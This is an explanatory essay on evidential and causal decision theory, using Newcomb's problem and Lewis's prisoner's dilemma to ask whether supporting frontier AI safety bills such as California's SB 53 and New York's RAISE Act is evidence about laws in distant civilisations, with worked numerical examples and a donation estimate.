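# Evidential Decision Theory and Support for AI Safety Legislation: Is a Law's Passage Evidence About Other Worlds?

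## Two ways to judge an act: by its news and by its effects

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure what the world is like or what her choice will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. Evidential decision theory and causal decision theory share this rule but differ on which probabilities to use.

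Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. The two views lead to the same choice in most cases. They differ when an act is evidence of something good that it does not cause.

Many political acts are of that kind. One person's letter, donation or vote in support of an AI safety bill will almost never decide whether it becomes law. It may still be evidence about what similar people are choosing, and some writers extend this idea to civilisations in a very large universe that are too distant for anyone here to affect or observe. An argument of this sort draws on separate literatures about voting, cooperation between distant civilisations, and a puzzle about two boxes that the philosopher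 Robert Nozick published in 1969. All three depend on the difference between an act's news and its effects.

### Desirability as news value

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He began with preference in general, which includes preferences about things a person cannot bring about, and then turned to choice. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he gives the example of preferring a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that one cannot affect the weather. To prefer sun in this sense is to be gladder to learn that tomorrow will be sunny than that it will be rainy. Jeffrey calls what this preference measures "desirability", and others call it news value.

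How good a piece of news is depends on what else it leads one to expect. Sun tomorrow is good news for someone with a picnic planned and poor news for a farmer in a drought. So the news value of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, with the likelier ways counting for more, as Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains. The most detailed of these ways are what philosophers call possible worlds: complete ways things might be, each of which leaves open nothing the person cares about. Let D(w) be the value she puts on world w, and P(w | A) the probability of w given that A is true. The news value of A is then:

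V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × D(w), summed over all worlds w

Jeffrey treated acts as propositions too. Choosing an act makes it true that one does it, so an act has a news value, just as tomorrow's weather does, and EDT ranks acts by that value. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, quotes Jeffrey's defence of this step, which is that there is no effective difference between preferring A to B as a news item and preferring A to B as an act, "for you make the news".

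An ordinary decision shows the formula at work. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam and who puts these values on the four possible outcomes:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study | 5 | −2 |

She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The news value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. The news value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

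In the table, the student is better off not studying whether she passes (5 rather than 1) or fails (−2 rather than −8). Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world, so not studying dominates studying. But not studying would plainly be a mistake here, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Reasoning from dominance is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. According to the textbook chapter, the whole disagreement between EDT and CDT is over what "independent" means. EDT requires that the act be no evidence about the state, while CDT requires only that the act have no influence on it.

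### The causal formula

Studying is evidence that the student will pass because studying helps her to pass. But there are other ways for one thing to be evidence of another, and Jeffrey's formula makes no distinction among them. In May 1972 Robert Stalnaker wrote to his fellow philosopher David Lewis with a proposed repair, published as Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*. Where Jeffrey used the probability of an outcome given the act, Stalnaker used the probability of a conditional statement: if I did this, that would result. With "A > w" short for "if A were done, w would result", the formula becomes:

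U(A) = Σ P(A > w) × D(w), summed over all worlds w

Stalnaker reasoned that someone deliberating wants to compare what will happen if she acts with what would happen if she did something else. If she considers a good state more probable given an act, she takes the act to be evidence of that state, but not necessarily to influence it. Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the proposal and brought it to a wider audience in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978. They introduced the letters V, for how auspicious an act is, and U, for how well it serves the agent's goals.

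The two formulas use "if" in two different senses. To work out what is likely *given that* she does A, the agent adds "I do A" to her other beliefs and revises her picture of the whole world to fit, including the past and places she will never reach. To work out what *would* happen if she did A, she holds fixed everything the act can't influence and traces its consequences.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, borrow a way of writing the theories from Gallow that makes the gap between them easy to see. Divide the facts about the world into those the act can influence and those it cannot, and let K stand for one complete way the second group might be. Let D(K and A) be the value to expect from doing A if K holds, with A's possible effects already averaged in. Then:

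EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × D(K and A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × D(K and A)

The only difference is that EDT uses P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent does A, where CDT uses the unconditional probability P(K). If her act is no evidence about anything it cannot influence, P(K | A) equals P(K) for every K and the two totals are the same.

### How an act can be evidence about what it cannot influence

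Two events are positively correlated for a person when she thinks they are more likely to happen together than they would be if they were unrelated. One event may cause the other, or a common cause may help cause both. In the second case, each event is evidence of the other, although neither affects the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a coin of unknown bias as its example. To add numbers, suppose that someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 3/4 of the time and the other half 1/4 of the time. Before any toss, the chance that the second toss will land heads is 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is 3/4 likely to be one that favors heads, so the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. The first toss does not affect the second, and placing the coin heads-up on the table by hand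 would not raise the chance. The coin's bias affects both results, and the first is evidence about the second only because it is evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second toss from the first, and philosophers therefore say that the bias "screens off" one toss from the other.

A human choice can play the same role as the first toss in this example. The character, habits of thought or circumstances that lead a person to choose as she does may also have had effects elsewhere.

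### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the standard case of such a choice. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend at Princeton, then made it famous with his 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles are dominance and maximising expected utility.

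A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all this, and she cares only about the money.

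| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she is 95% confident that the predictor has forecast her correctly, whichever way she goes. (The textbook chapter uses the same figure, with pounds for dollars.) The news values are:

- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

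EDT therefore recommends taking one box by a wide margin. If the player learned that she was about to leave the thousand behind, that would be excellent news, because it would mean that the million is probably there.

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it out, and nothing the player does now can change that. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box gets her $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets her $1,000 and taking only the opaque box gets her nothing. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. This is a dominance argument like the student's, but a causal decision theorist will point out that studying affects the exam result, while choosing a box does not affect what is in it.

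The causal formula gives the same answer. Let q be the player's probability that the million is in the box. Since her choice has no influence on that, q goes into both sums unchanged:

- One box: q × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, and q can be anything. This does not mean that the player must ignore what she knows about herself. If she is fairly sure that she will end up taking both boxes, she should also be fairly sure that the opaque one is empty. Gallow works through this dependence for a variant of the problem, and for the present sums it looks like this:

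| Her probability that she will take both boxes | Causal value of one box | Causal value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | $50,000 | $51,000 |

In each row, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one. Someone who follows CDT compares the acts within a row, keeping her view of the opaque box the same for both. Someone who follows EDT compares two opposite corners of the table. She values one-boxing at 950,000, as a person who knows she will take one box would, and two-boxing at 51,000, as a person who knows she will take both would.

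The predictor can be much less accurate than 95%. In Gallow's variant, the sure prize is $10,000 and the predictor is right only 51% of the time, yet leaving the sure prize behind still has the higher news value, at $510,000 compared with $500,000 for taking everything. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice for more than fifty years, and Jeffrey himself came to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision.

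### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, but Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that people face the same choice all the time in a more familiar form, the prisoner's dilemma. Two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse.

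The usual story involves confessions and prison terms. Lewis changed the payoffs to money. Each player may take $1,000 or decline it, and if a player declines, the *other* player receives $1,000,000. Declining is the cooperative act. For either player the possible winnings are:

| | The other declines | The other takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes the thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

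These are the sums from Newcomb's problem, in the same places. What the other player does has replaced what the predictor did.

Lewis reached the identity by removing inessential details from the original story. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the player cannot affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on some process whose result could have been used to make one. The best such process would be a simulation, in which a replica of the player faces a replica of her situation. An imperfect replica can still have some predictive power, and Lewis observed that the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament.

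How alike must the two players be before EDT and CDT disagree? *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a paper that applies Lewis's argument to voting, works out the answer with a single number. Let c be the chance that both players choose alike, and assume that it is the same whichever choice one makes. The news values are:

- Declining: 1,000,000 × c + 0 × (1 − c)
- Taking: 1,000 × c + 1,001,000 × (1 − c)

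The second line simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × c. Declining is therefore better news when 2,000,000 × c is greater than 1,001,000, or when c is greater than 0.5005. Two strangers whose choices match only slightly more often than two coin tosses would meet this condition.

Lewis's own statement is more general, and the extra generality matters. He did not assume that a match is equally likely whichever way the player chooses. Let s be the probability that the other player declines given that I decline, and t the probability that the other takes given that I take. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, which is 0.001 if value goes by money. Declining then brings an expected s millions. Taking brings the thousand plus an expected (1 − t) millions. Declining is better news when s is greater than r + (1 − t), and rearranging gives:

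(s + t) / 2 > (1 + r) / 2 = 0.5005

So the 0.5005 threshold strictly applies to an average of two conditional probabilities. Equivalently, the other player declines with probability s if I decline and 1 − t if I take, and EDT favours declining whenever s exceeds 1 − t by more than r. The other player must therefore be more likely to decline if I decline than if I take, by over a tenth of a percentage point. How likely the other player is to decline overall makes no difference. Suppose I put that probability at 90.2% if I decline and 90% if I take. Declining is then worth $902,000 as news, and taking is worth $901,000.

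The threshold is low because the thousand is worth so little compared with the million. If it were worth half as much, r would be 0.5 and the average would have to exceed 0.75. In the textbook chapter's version with prison terms, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. EDT then favours silence only when the chance of a match is above two in three, and the chapter's example assumes 80%. Below the threshold, as Lewis noted, there is no dispute, because both theories favour the selfish act. The less a player gives up by cooperating, compared with what the other's cooperation is worth, the weaker the correlation needed for the two theories to disagree.

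Lewis pointed out that two players may be alike because both are rational, or because both are prone to the same sort of irrationality. Only the conditional probabilities matter to the evidential calculation, whatever makes the players alike.

CDT favours taking the thousand however similar the players are, even if they are perfect replicas. I can't influence the other player's choice, which determines whether I receive the million, so taking the thousand leaves me a thousand dollars richer either way. Lewis himself held this view. But the verdict depends on each player wanting money only for herself. As *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* notes, players who wanted the largest total for the two of them would both decline under CDT as well, since declining costs one of them a thousand dollars and causes the other to receive a million. Among people who care about the same public good,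 then, the two theories disagree when one person's contribution will probably change nothing and its expected effects are too small to justify the effort of making it.

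## The argument for supporting a bill, set out as a Newcomb problem

AI safety legislation places duties on companies that build the most capable AI models, which lawmakers call "frontier" models. It aims to prevent very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Three state bills, two from California and one from New York, show what these laws require and how little a supporter can be sure of getting.

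### Three state bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would have cost over $100 million to train, according to his office in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Developers would have had to test these models for safety before release and protect them against cyberattacks. The state's Attorney General could have acted against a developer whose irresponsible behaviour caused severe harm, or whose negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and set up a working group of experts to recommend an alternative.

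Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It is mainly a transparency law. Wiener's office explained in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the largest developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal serious risks. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break these rules, but the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

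New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Eight days earlier, as Alston & Bird point out, President Trump had issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The original bill covered companies based on their spending on computing. The agreed changes replaced that test with a $500 million revenue threshold, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes. Legislators who had backed the bill therefore got a somewhat different law from the one they had supported.

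Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which must publish and follow a plan for managing risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

By October 2026 Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would also require independent audits and perhaps limit the computing power AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

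Members of Congress have been working on national rules that could displace the state laws, known as federal pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed to pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). So a supporter of a state bill has to allow for a veto, for amendments, and for Congress replacing the law with something weaker or stronger.

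### Five premises

Consider someone who thinks that a bill of this kind would do good and is deciding whether to support it. Her support could be a vote, a donation or a letter to her representative. If she is a legislator, it could be her vote in the chamber. The evidential argument for supporting the bill runs as follows:

1. Supporting the bill has a cost.
2. Her support has only a small chance of making the difference between the bill's passage and its failure. This is its *pivotal chance*.
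3. Her choice is correlated with choices in other worlds, so good AI laws are more probable there given that she supports the bill than given that she does not.
4. Good AI laws in other worlds are valuable to her.
5. She should choose the act with the highest news value.

Therefore, she should support the bill.

"Other worlds" here means actual distant civilisations, if any exist, that nobody on Earth can affect or observe. It does not mean the "possible worlds" in Jeffrey's formula.

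No published work seems to make this whole argument for AI legislation, but each part has a history. The first two premises are the usual starting point for work on why people vote. That work also includes the idea that one voter's choice is evidence about what similar voters will do, which premise 3 extends to distant civilisations. Writers on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) have made the same extension, proposing that agents in a vast universe should act partly for each other's values because their choices are correlated. Premise 4 concerns what the supporter cares about, and it is false of anyone indifferent to strangers she will never meet. Premise 5 is EDT itself, which causal decision theorists reject.

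The cost in premise 1 can include more than money or time. In the United States, political donations are public record, and officials may hold a past donation against a donor who later applies for a government job.

Premise 2 is true of most people but not everyone. When SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk, his chance of being pivotal was close to one. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, also had far more influence than an ordinary supporter. In New York, a bill comes to a vote only if the legislature's leaders schedule it. Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations, credits Bores with using a lot of political capital to get the RAISE Act scheduled despite heavy lobbying by technology companies.

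The conclusion does not depend on premise 2. If her chance of being pivotal were large, she would have a stronger reason to support the bill, and that reason would be valid under CDT. A small chance matters because the expected effects of her support may then be worth less than what she gives up to provide it, in which case only the evidence in premise 3 could justify supporting the bill.

The conclusion depends on quantities that the five premises leave out. Even if her choice is correlated with choices elsewhere and she values good laws there, the correlation may be too weak to justify spending an afternoon writing letters. Premise 3 also combines two claims, that her choice is evidence about what people like her choose in other worlds and that those people's choices affect which laws their worlds adopt. If her counterparts are as powerless as she is, their support will rarely change a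 law, and the correlation will have to cover a great many people or worlds to be worth much.

### How the bill resembles the boxes

The parts of the argument match the parts of Newcomb's problem:

| Newcomb's problem | Supporting a bill |
|---|---|
| The visible $1,000 | The cost she saves by not supporting the bill |
| The million in the opaque box | Good AI laws in other worlds |
| Taking only the opaque box | Supporting the bill |
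| Taking both boxes | Not supporting the bill |
| The predictor, whose forecast matches the player's choice | Ways of reasoning that she shares with people elsewhere |

The supporter gives up time or money that she could certainly have kept, as the one-boxer gives up the thousand dollars. Her support is evidence about whether other worlds have good laws, but it has no influence on whether they do.

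The political case has no predictor, but in Lewis's version of the problem another person facing the same choice takes the predictor's place. A distant civilisation debating its own AI law would contain many such people. They and the supporter might reach the same decision because they weigh reasons in the same way, and that shared way of reasoning would be a common cause of their choices.

In Lewis's game, a player who declines the thousand causes the other player to receive a million, whereas a supporter on Earth does nothing for the people of other worlds. But the argument doesn't require an exchange of benefits, only that she would be glad to learn that those people had good laws. Her act has the same news value even though she will never find out whether they do.

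### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two theories give different recommendations. The units can be whatever the supporter uses to compare costs with benefits.

- C, the cost of her support, is 100.
- L, the value of the law here, is 10^8, or a hundred million.
- p, her pivotal chance, is 10^-7, or one in ten million.
- R, the value of good AI laws in other worlds, is 10^9, or a billion.
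- e, the *evidential shift*, is 10^-6, or one in a million. This is the probability of good laws in other worlds given that she supports the bill, minus their probability given that she does not.

Her support has an expected effect worth p × L, which is 10. The evidence it gives about other worlds is worth e × R, which is 1,000. The theories agree on the first of these sums, but only EDT counts the second:

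| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on the bill | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence about other worlds | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cost | −100 | −100 |
| Value of supporting, compared with not supporting | −90 | 910 |

CDT tells her to stay at home and EDT tells her to support the bill. The general conditions for supporting it are:

CDT: p × L > C

EDT: p × L + e × R > C

Rearranging the second condition gives the smallest evidential shift that would justify her support under EDT:

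e > (C − p × L) / R = (100 − 10) / 10^9 = 9 × 10^-8

The threshold is the 90 units of cost that the causal gain does not cover, divided by a billion, so a shift of about one in eleven million would be enough. Lewis's game has a condition of the same form, but its threshold, the thousand divided by the million, is much higher at 0.001.

As in Lewis's game, only the difference between the two conditional probabilities matters. A difference of one in a million is worth 1,000 units, however likely she thought good laws elsewhere were to begin with.

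The threshold is this low only because R is so large, and R is an invented number. If good laws in other worlds were worth a million to her instead of a billion, she would need a shift of 9 × 10^-5, which is a thousand times greater. The shift in the example is also invented, and nobody can measure the real one, so it may fall short of even a low threshold. Someone facing Newcomb's predictor could in principle look up how often it was right about earlier players, but no one can check how often people on Earth and people in distant civilisations have chosen alike.

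The example simplifies by treating good laws elsewhere as a single outcome that either exists or does not. In a large universe, some civilisations would have good laws and others would not, and the supporter would add up the expected gain from each. If there were a thousand civilisations, with good laws worth a million units in each, and supporting the bill were evidence that raised the probability of good laws in each by one in a million, the total would again be 1,000 units.

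The example also assumes that her choice is no evidence about what other people on Earth will do. If it is evidence, her support raises the probability of passage by more than her chance of being pivotal. An additional rise of one in a hundred thousand would be worth 10^-5 × 10^8, or 1,000 units, which is as much as all the evidence about other worlds is worth in the example. Work on voting has concentrated on this local kind of evidence.

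### Where the likeness fails

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether or not the million is there. Not supporting a bill isn't guaranteed to be better, because support has some causal effect. The table uses the invented numbers and leaves out the value of laws in other worlds, which would add the same amount to both entries in any column.

| | The bill passes either way | The bill fails either way | Her support decides it |
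|---|---|---|---|
| She supports it | 99,999,900 | −100 | 99,999,900 |
| She does not | 100,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing leaves her better off by 100 in the first two columns, but worse off by almost a hundred million in the third. Not supporting the bill therefore does not dominate supporting it, and a causal decision theorist can't use the simple argument for taking both boxes. His advice about the bill, unlike his advice about Newcomb's boxes, depends on the numbers. He has to multiply the hundred million by the one-in-ten-million chance that the third column is the true one, and compare the result with the 100 she loses by supporting the bill.

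For some numbers the two theories agree. With the other figures unchanged, the following table shows how the evidential shift that EDT requires falls as the pivotal chance rises:

| Pivotal chance | Expected effect on the bill | Evidential shift needed for EDT to favour support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | more than 10 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | more than 9 × 10^-8 |
| 5 in 10 million | 50 | more than 5 × 10^-8 |
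| 9 in 10 million | 90 | more than 1 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | more than 0 |

If her chance of being pivotal is above one in a million, the causal gain alone exceeds the cost. Both theories then recommend supporting the bill, unless her support is evidence of *worse* laws in other worlds. If the causal and evidential gains together are less than the cost, both theories recommend doing nothing. They disagree only when the causal gain is less than the cost but the evidential gain makes up the difference. The smaller that difference, the less evidence about other worlds she needs for evidential decision theory to recommend support.

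The political prospects of a law affect this calculation through L. If she thinks there is an even chance that Congress will override a state law before it does any good, the expected value of passage falls by half, to fifty million. Someone with a pivotal chance of one in a million, who had just broken even, now expects to gain 50 causally and lose 100. Under CDT she should not support the bill, while under EDT she still should if the shift is above 5 × 10^-8. The threat of pre-emption makes little difference for someone with a pivotal chance of one in ten million. Her causal gain drops from 10 to 5, and the shift she needs rises only from 9 × 10^-8 to 9.5 × 10^-8.

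### A case that rests on effects alone

Support for Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, is a real example of political support that people have tried to justify by its effects. On 20 October 2025 he announced that he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and Neyman published an estimate the same day of how much a donation would help him. A donation to a candidate affects legislation less directly than support for a bill does, but the chance that it changes the result is easier to estimate, because there are records of turnout and margins from past elections.

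The district is safely Democratic, so the estimate covered only the primary. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes and estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000. He guessed that $300 of campaign spending would win one more voter. At that price, $300,000 would win 1,000 voters and add 1.6 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning, or about $190,000 per point.

Neyman then adjusted the figure for timing. A campaign that raises a lot of money early looks strong, which attracts endorsements and discourages rivals, so he counted a dollar given on the first day as worth $2.50 given in 2026. That lowered the cost to about $75,000 per point. He also allowed about 10% for the chance that a political fund backed by the technology industry would respond by spending more against Bores. His final figure was $85,000 per percentage point for donations on the first day and $105,000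 for donations later in 2025.

At $85,000 per percentage point, the legal maximum donation of $7,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 points. It would therefore have roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of deciding the election, which is thousands of times greater than the chance in the invented example. The donation would be worthwhile on causal grounds for anyone who thought a Bores victory was worth more than spending $8.5 million on other good uses.

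Neyman thought it was worth far more. He estimated that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by five percentage points. Congress accounted for perhaps a tenth of that, and having Bores there might make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold higher office, and arrived at a reduction in risk of 1 in 5,000 if Bores won. Multiplied by the pivotal chance, that comes to about 1.6 in ten million for a $7,000 donation. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the donation would save about 1,300 lives in expectation. Even if Neyman's guesses were wrong by a factor of a hundred, a donor who accepted the rest of his reasoning might still want to give. The calculation does not depend on correlated choices or other worlds.

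Michael Dickens, who also writes about where to donate, checked the first half of this estimate, from the donation to the election result. He rebuilt the model with ranges in place of most of Neyman's single numbers and judged its structure very reasonable, but the ranges made the answer much less certain. The middle 50% of his estimates ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point, compared with $49,000 to $210,000 in what he took to be Neyman's range for donations later in 2025. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of winning a vote. Dickens did not estimate how much good a victory would do, which he considered much harder.

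With a range that wide, a causal decision theorist could be unsure what to do. At $36,000 per point, a donor should give if she values a victory at more than $3.6 million. At $380,000 per point, she should give only if she values it at more than $38 million. A donor who valued a victory at $10 million would be close to breaking even on Neyman's estimate for late 2025, and under EDT a small amount of evidence about choices elsewhere could settle whether she should give.

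In April 2026, Neyman revised his cost estimate upward. He now thought that $3,500 would win about five votes, down from about twelve, and would raise Bores's chance of victory by a little over 0.01 percentage points, at a cost of nearly $350,000 per point. Bores had raised more than Neyman expected, and outside groups were spending heavily on the race, so each additional dollar had less effect. One of those groups, Leading the Future, had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against Bores. Neyman suspected that the attacks had helped Bores by bringing favourable press coverage, and raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20% to 30%.

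Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won the primary on 23 June 2026 (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026; Strauss, *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*, 2026). Neyman had thought throughout that Bores would probably lose, so the defeat is very weak evidence of whether Neyman's price per percentage point was right.

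## Passage as evidence and support as evidence

The passage of an AI safety bill may be a sign that other civilisations are also dealing sensibly with AI. Even if it is, it does not follow that someone who uses EDT has a reason to support such bills on the grounds that her support makes this good news more likely.

Her reasoning involves three propositions:

- She supports the bill.
- The bill passes.
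- Other worlds regulate AI well.

Premise 3 of the argument for supporting a bill connects her support directly to other worlds, but she has tried to show this in two steps, from her support to passage and from passage to other worlds. Her support can make passage more likely, and passage can make good laws elsewhere more likely, without her support making those laws any more likely. To see why, it helps to know which other worlds she means and what a law on Earth could be evidence of.

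### Four meanings of "other worlds"

The argument is about distant civilisations. People disagree about whether these would be similar enough to ours for events here to be evidence about them.

"Other worlds" can also mean the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch. People disagree about whether such branches exist and whether choices in one are evidence about choices in another.

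The merely possible worlds in Jeffrey's formula represent a person's uncertainty about the one world she lives in, and they have no frequencies for her to learn about. When a bill passes, she rules out the possible worlds in which it failed, but she does not learn that more of the others have good laws than she had thought. David Lewis believed that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Even on his view, the collection of worlds is the same whatever happens in this one, so no event here could be evidence that the collection is better than expected.

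Finally, people may be thinking of other states and countries. These differ from the rest because a law in one place can cause laws in another.

### Laws as models for other places on Earth

In his signing statement, Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that New York's RAISE Act copies California's text directly in many places and borrows its definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Hochul negotiated changes that removed a ban on deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury and brought the text closer to SB 53, probably because people saw California's approach as less likely to provoke the industry. *The new frontier*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,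 calls this alignment a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

Illinois followed California and New York in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill modelled on theirs, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The Illinois bill went further by requiring outside evaluations, which legislators in the other two states had considered and dropped. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, describes the states as test beds whose experience could shape a federal law.

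Failed bills can also have influence. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. This "kill switch" was one of its most controversial provisions, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it.

A law can also affect other places by signalling what the public will accept. If legislators in one state vote for an AI bill and keep their seats, legislators elsewhere learn that doing the same is less risky than they had feared. But voters in Illinois may want an AI law for the same reasons as voters in California, whether or not they have heard of SB 53. To that extent, California's law is evidence about Illinois without causing anything there.

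When a law leads to others, CDT counts the benefit as fully as EDT does. In the invented example, the law was worth a hundred million and the supporter had a one in ten million chance of being pivotal. If passage led two more states to adopt equally good laws, its value would triple and her expected causal gain would rise from 10 to 30, which is still less than the 100 she gives up by supporting it. She would break even under CDT only if the original law and its copies were worth a billion in total.

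### Estimating a rate from one law

Distant civilisations can't copy California's laws, so a law passed here could only be evidence about theirs. It could be evidence even if the laws had no common cause. Stern illustrates this in *The Chances of Choices* with two meteorologists who forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. The pessimist gives each event a high chance, say 80%, and the optimist gives each 40%. Both treat the two events as unconnected. You know that one of them has the chances right, but not which, so you start by giving bad air in Shanghai a probability of 60%.

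You then see rain outside your window in New Orleans. Rain is twice as likely if the pessimist is right, so the probability that he is right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of bad air in Shanghai becomes 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 67%. The rain is evidence about Shanghai only because you were unsure of the chances.

The passage of a bill could be evidence in the same way. Let r be the unknown rate at which civilisations with advanced AI regulate it well, and suppose for now that passage would show that Earth has done so. Someone who has no idea what r is might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, and its average is 1/2. Passage is more likely the higher r is, so when the bill passes she gives each value of r a weight proportional to r itself. The new average is:

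∫ r² dr / ∫ r dr = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

One law has raised the expected rate by almost 17 percentage points. But most of that increase comes from how little she claimed to know beforehand. Statisticians often describe opinions about an unknown rate with beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has an average of a / (a + b), and one success adds 1 to a. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A person with a Beta(50, 50) prior is in the position of someone who began with a uniform prior and then saw 49 civilisations regulate well and 49 fail to. For her, one more success makes little difference:

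| Opinion before the bill passes | Expected rate before | Expected rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 1/2 | 2/3, or 66.7% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 1/2 | 6/11, or 54.5% |
| Beta(50, 50) | 1/2 | 51/101, or 50.5% |
| Certain that the rate is 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All four people started with the same expected rate. They differ only in how sure they were of it.

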